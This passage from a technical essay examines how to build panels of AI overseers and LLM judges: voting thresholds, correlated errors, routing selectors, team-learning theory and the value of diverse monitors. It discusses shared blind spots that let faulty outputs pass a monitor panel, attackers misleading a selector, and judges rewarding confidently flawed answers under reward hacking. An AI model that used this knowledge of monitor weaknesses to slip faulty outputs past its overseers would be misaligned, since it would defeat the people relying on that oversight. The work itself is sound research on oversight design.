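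The panel is a noisy version of a [1,3] team. If only one kind of fault can occur in a given deployment, and nobody knows which, each specialist has roughly the right criterion for one possible standard. The team guarantees only one success, but the vote requires two. If each specialist caught 90% of two kinds of fault, with two specialists covering each kind, a majority vote would catch 82% of faults. But when the task is to learn functions, a team that guarantees two successes out of three can learn nothing that a single learner can't, as Pitt and Smith's rule implies.

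Raising an alarm when any member flags a fault works here because the specialists are usually silent about faults they don't understand. The rule fails in the earlier toy panel, where one overseer always flags some action even if everything is permitted. If overseers tend to reject whatever is unfamiliar, and each can recognise one kind of acceptable output, it would make more sense to accept an output when any one of them approves it.

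False alarms are the main drawback of letting any member object. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested up to three safety classifiers as detectors of changes in a system's inputs. The best classifier detected 46 of 49 changes, the best pair detected 48, and adding the third made no difference. The panel's false-alarm rate lies between the highest member's rate and the sum of all the members' rates, so for the three specialists it is between 2% and 6%. Guaranteeing a panel rate of 2% would require each specialist to flag no more than 0.67% of sound programs, which would probably make it miss more faults.

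A perfect selector would remove about two thirds of the false alarms and catch almost as many faults. It has to identify which kind of fault a program might contain, but not whether the program contains one. With a selector that chose the right specialist only 80% of the time, the panel would catch 73% of the faults. A stronger selector that picked a correct verdict whenever any member gave one would catch 91% with almost no false alarms. But it would have to identify the correct verdict whenever the members disagreed. No algorithm can always do this for a team that no single learner can replace, as the earlier argument about merging rules shows.

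### Selectors in practice

*Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) uses a small labelled sample to decide which judges to call. The method drops judges that add nothing to the current panel, calls generally useful ones on every case, and calls specialists only on the types of case where they help. It must recognise these types from information available before it calls the specialist.

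On LLMBar, which tests judgments about which of two responses is better, the best single judge was right 68.2% of the time, the full panel of seven 66.9%, and the selector 73.3%, using an average of 3.5 judges per case. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the full panel of five did slightly better than the selector, at 93.1% to 92.0%. A trained combination of all seven judges gave more accurate probability estimates than the selector on two of three versions of LLMBar and about equally accurate ones on the third. It cost roughly twice as much as the selector.

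The LLMBar selector could use the benchmark's labels for item types, including whether an item was adversarial. A real attack has no such label, so a selector for overseers would have to infer the type of case from the output, and an attacker could try to mislead it.

In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a model for each of ten judges to predict whether the judge's score will be close to a human expert's, using features of the text such as length, complexity and topic. For each new case, the system selects the judges predicted to be most reliable and averages their scores, giving more weight to those with higher predicted reliability. The resulting scores matched human judgments better than those of single judges or fixed panels. In tests on two tasks, panels of about five to eight judges worked best, which suggests that the predictions were useful but not accurate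 enough to rely on a single judge for each case.

### Setting the threshold by cost

If faulty and good outputs are equally common and the members judge both equally well, using a majority vote means treating a missed fault and a rejected good output as equally serious. Developers can instead choose how many approvals an output needs. Under an any-member alarm, it needs approval from every member.

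Suppose five independent members each approve 80% of good outputs and 20% of faulty ones, and half of all outputs are faulty. An output with exactly three approvals is then four times as likely to be good as faulty, so it is worth accepting unless a false acceptance is more than four times as bad as a false rejection. An output with exactly four approvals is 64 times as likely to be good as faulty. The best rule therefore requires three approvals if a false acceptance is between 1/4 and 4 times as bad as a false rejection, four if it is between 4 and 64 times as bad, and all five if it is more than 64 times as bad. If only 1% of outputs are faulty, these cut-offs are 99 times higher.

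If the panel of three specialists raises an alarm whenever any one member flags a program, instead of by majority vote, it catches 82 more faults per 10,000 programs and raises about 570 more false alarms. The change is worthwhile if missing a fault is more than about seven times as bad as a false alarm.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, prove that the best number of approvals to require never falls as accepting a faulty output becomes more harmful. Raising the threshold from k to k+1 approvals affects only outputs with exactly k approvals, and the case for rejecting those outputs gets stronger as the harm from accepting a faulty one increases. The result holds whether or not the members' errors are correlated.

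Their simplest model of correlation gives each member i a score on each output:

Zᵢ = √ρ W + √(1 − ρ) εᵢ

W is a random influence common to all members, and εᵢ is a random influence on member i alone. These influences are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. A member approves an output if its score falls below a cut-off chosen to match that member's approval rate. The correlation between scores, ρ, may differ between good and faulty outputs. ρ is usually higher than the correlation between the resulting errors. For example, if members err 20% of the time, a ρ of 0.6 gives an error correlation of about 0.37.

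In a very large committee, the individual influences average out but W does not. If each member is right with probability p, above 1/2, an infinitely large majority is still wrong with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, the majority errs about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one member. The middle 90% of correlations that Li and Hai measured between open-weight models from different families ran from about 0.24 to 0.85. At those values, between 21% and 90% of a single member's error would remain in an infinitely large committee.

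Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks: checking claims against evidence, finding arithmetic errors in solutions, reviewing programs and telling true answers from common misconceptions. They estimated the models' error rates and correlations on half of the items, then predicted how well committees would do on the other half. Assuming independent errors explained 84.0% of the variation in committee losses, the one-factor model explained 90.6%, and a version with a separate correlation for each pair of models explained 96.7%. Part of this variation comes from differences between tasks and costs, which even the independence model can partly predict.

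Most of the practical gain came from choosing a threshold to suit the costs of the two kinds of error. On a scale that combines both, majority voting had an average loss of 60.25. Choosing the threshold as if errors were independent lowered this to 52.50, and accounting for correlations lowered it to 50.77. Li and Hai averaged over cost ratios that ranged from 1/4 to 4 after weighting for how common faulty outputs are. These results make it hard to justify defaulting to majority voting when developers know the costs of the two errors.

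Correlation can also make unanimous approval evidence that an output is faulty. Suppose nine members share a blind spot that makes them all approve the same 10% of faulty outputs. Each member independently approves 25% of the other faulty outputs and 75% of good ones. All nine then approve 10% of faulty outputs but only 7.5% of good ones. Exactly eight approve 22.5% of good outputs and less than 0.01% of faulty ones, so an output with one objection is much more likely to be good than an output with none.

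In Li and Hai's model, this kind of reversal can happen when errors are more correlated on faulty outputs than on good ones. The average correlations between open-weight models from different families were similar on the two kinds of output, about 0.60 and 0.58, but individual pairs differed more.

### Errors that averaging leaves in place

Panels can also choose among outputs instead of approving or rejecting them. A model writes several candidate answers, each judge scores them, and the developer uses the answer with the highest average. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) examines which of the judges' errors survive this process.

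Suppose a sound answer deserves 7 points and receives 7 from each of three judges. A flawed but confident answer deserves 5, but all three judges give it 3 extra points for its confidence. They also make individual errors of +1, 0 and −1, so their scores are 9, 8 and 7. Averaging cancels the individual errors but not the shared one, so the flawed answer wins with 8 points.

If each judge's error is the sum of a shared part c and an independent individual part u, the average of J judges has an error variance of Var(c) + Var(u)/J. Adding judges reduces only the second term. The expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the judges' scores around their average, is (J − 1)/J × Var(u), which doesn't depend on c.

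The three scores in the example would be the same if the confident answer really deserved 8. So no calculation that uses only the scores can distinguish a shared error from real quality. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general and conclude that finding shared errors requires outside evidence or further assumptions. If the outside evidence is another judge's score, that judge's own errors will look like errors shared by the whole panel. Two outside measures with independent errors, such as an exact test and a judge from outside the panel, can remove this distortion, but the independence of their errors is also an assumption.

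With more candidates to choose from, the panel is more likely to pick one that it overrates. Leaving aside errors that raise every candidate's score equally, if the error in the average score has variance v and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the chosen answer's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average, where K is the number of candidates. If there are 32 candidates and the judges' errors have a standard deviation of one point and a correlation of 0.5, this bound is 2.6 points for one judge, 2.1 for four and 1.9 for infinitely many.

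Afrin and Shihab tested five judges on 120 school-mathematics problems with 32 candidate answers each. At least one candidate was correct for about 37% of the problems. The plain average chose a correct answer for 10.0% of all problems, the best single judge for 7.5%, and four more elaborate rules for between 9.2% and 10.8%. None of these rules differed reliably from the plain average. The panel beat its average member by 2.8 percentage points, but the model that wrote the candidates was so weak that the test provides little evidence about stronger models.

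### Kinds of learner that every team needs

Changing the voting rule cannot make up for a missing specialist. In *On Duality in Learning and the Selection of Learning Teams*, Apsītis, Freivalds and Smith (1996) fix a class of functions and ask which learners can learn it. They show how to distinguish several kinds of learner, all of which must be on any team that learns the class.

According to Apsītis (1995), in *Topological considerations in composing teams of learning machines*, this happens for every class of functions that no single learner can identify in the limit. One can divide all learners into several families so that every successful team has members from each family. For teams of two, we can derive such a division from the theorem about majorities:

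1. Draw a line between two learners if they form a successful [1,2] team for the class.
2. Suppose three learners are all joined to one another. No two of them can fail on the same target, so at least two always succeed. The laboratory director's procedure could then merge them into one successful learner, which contradicts the assumption that there is none.
3. The same argument rules out any closed loop with an odd number of learners. In a loop of five, for example, two neighbours can never fail together, so at most two of the five fail.
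4. A network without odd loops can have two colours, with every line joining learners of different colours. The colours are the two families.

For one-shot learning, Apsītis reports that whether such families exist depends on the class. The earlier [2,3] team shows how they can fail to exist. One member predicts a free value of 0, another predicts 1, and the third waits to see it. Exactly one member fails on each target, so any two of the three form a successful team. Any division of the learners into two families puts at least two of these three in the same family, and that pair succeeds without the other family.

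*Unions of identifiable classes of total recursive functions* (Apsītis, Freivalds and colleagues, 1992) gives a related test of whether specialists are necessary. For learning in the limit, if each pair of three function classes has a single learner, then one learner can learn all three, as in the earlier example of targets X, Y and Z. Applying this repeatedly extends it to any finite number of classes. So if several learnable classes require a team, some pair of them has no single learner. One-shot learning requires checking larger groups, because three classes can be learnable in pairs but not all together. With four classes, it is enough that each group of three has a single learner. *Closedness properties in team learning of recursive functions* (Smotrovs, 1997) shows that one can restate such questions about combining classes as questions about teams.

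### Relevant diversity among overseers

These theorems group learners into families by what they can learn. Two models from different companies may therefore belong to the same family, and two differently trained versions of one model may belong to different families. By analogy, a developer should choose overseers for the standards or faults they can handle. Using a different vendor matters only if it changes what the overseers can handle.

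Suppose the panel has one specialist for security holes and one for calculation errors, but none for privacy leaks. If the three kinds of fault are equally common and any member can raise the alarm alone, the panel catches about 64% of all faults. Adding a second security specialist from another company, with completely independent errors, raises this to 68%. Adding a privacy specialist instead raises it to 91%, even if it comes from the same company as the other two. Both additions produce the same number of false alarms.

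Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to use models from different developers. Kohli and Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer make somewhat more similar mistakes. Among open-weight models, Li and Hai found an average correlation on faulty outputs of 0.48 within model families and 0.60 between them, but after they controlled for the task and the models' abilities, the difference was too uncertain to show an effect in either direction. Using different models did help, because repeated answers from one model were almost copies of one another.

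Zhu and colleagues propose measuring a judge more directly, by how much it improves predictions of the correct label once the other judges' verdicts are known. By this measure, a weak judge can be valuable if it distinguishes cases that the rest of the panel confuses, while a strong judge can be redundant. A developer could apply this to overseers by collecting known faults that the current panel misses, then checking how many of them a candidate catches and how many sound outputs it wrongly flags.

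Overseers are more likely to pass this test if they differ in ways that affect what they can detect, for example if one inspects a program's code while another runs it. Different names or prompts are not enough unless they change which faults the overseers miss.

The test can show that a panel misses a kind of fault only if the labelled faults include that kind. If the collection contains no privacy leaks, a privacy specialist will look redundant even if the panel needs one. So developers also need people to look for new kinds of fault, and should not remove a specialist merely because it has found nothing in the cases collected so far.
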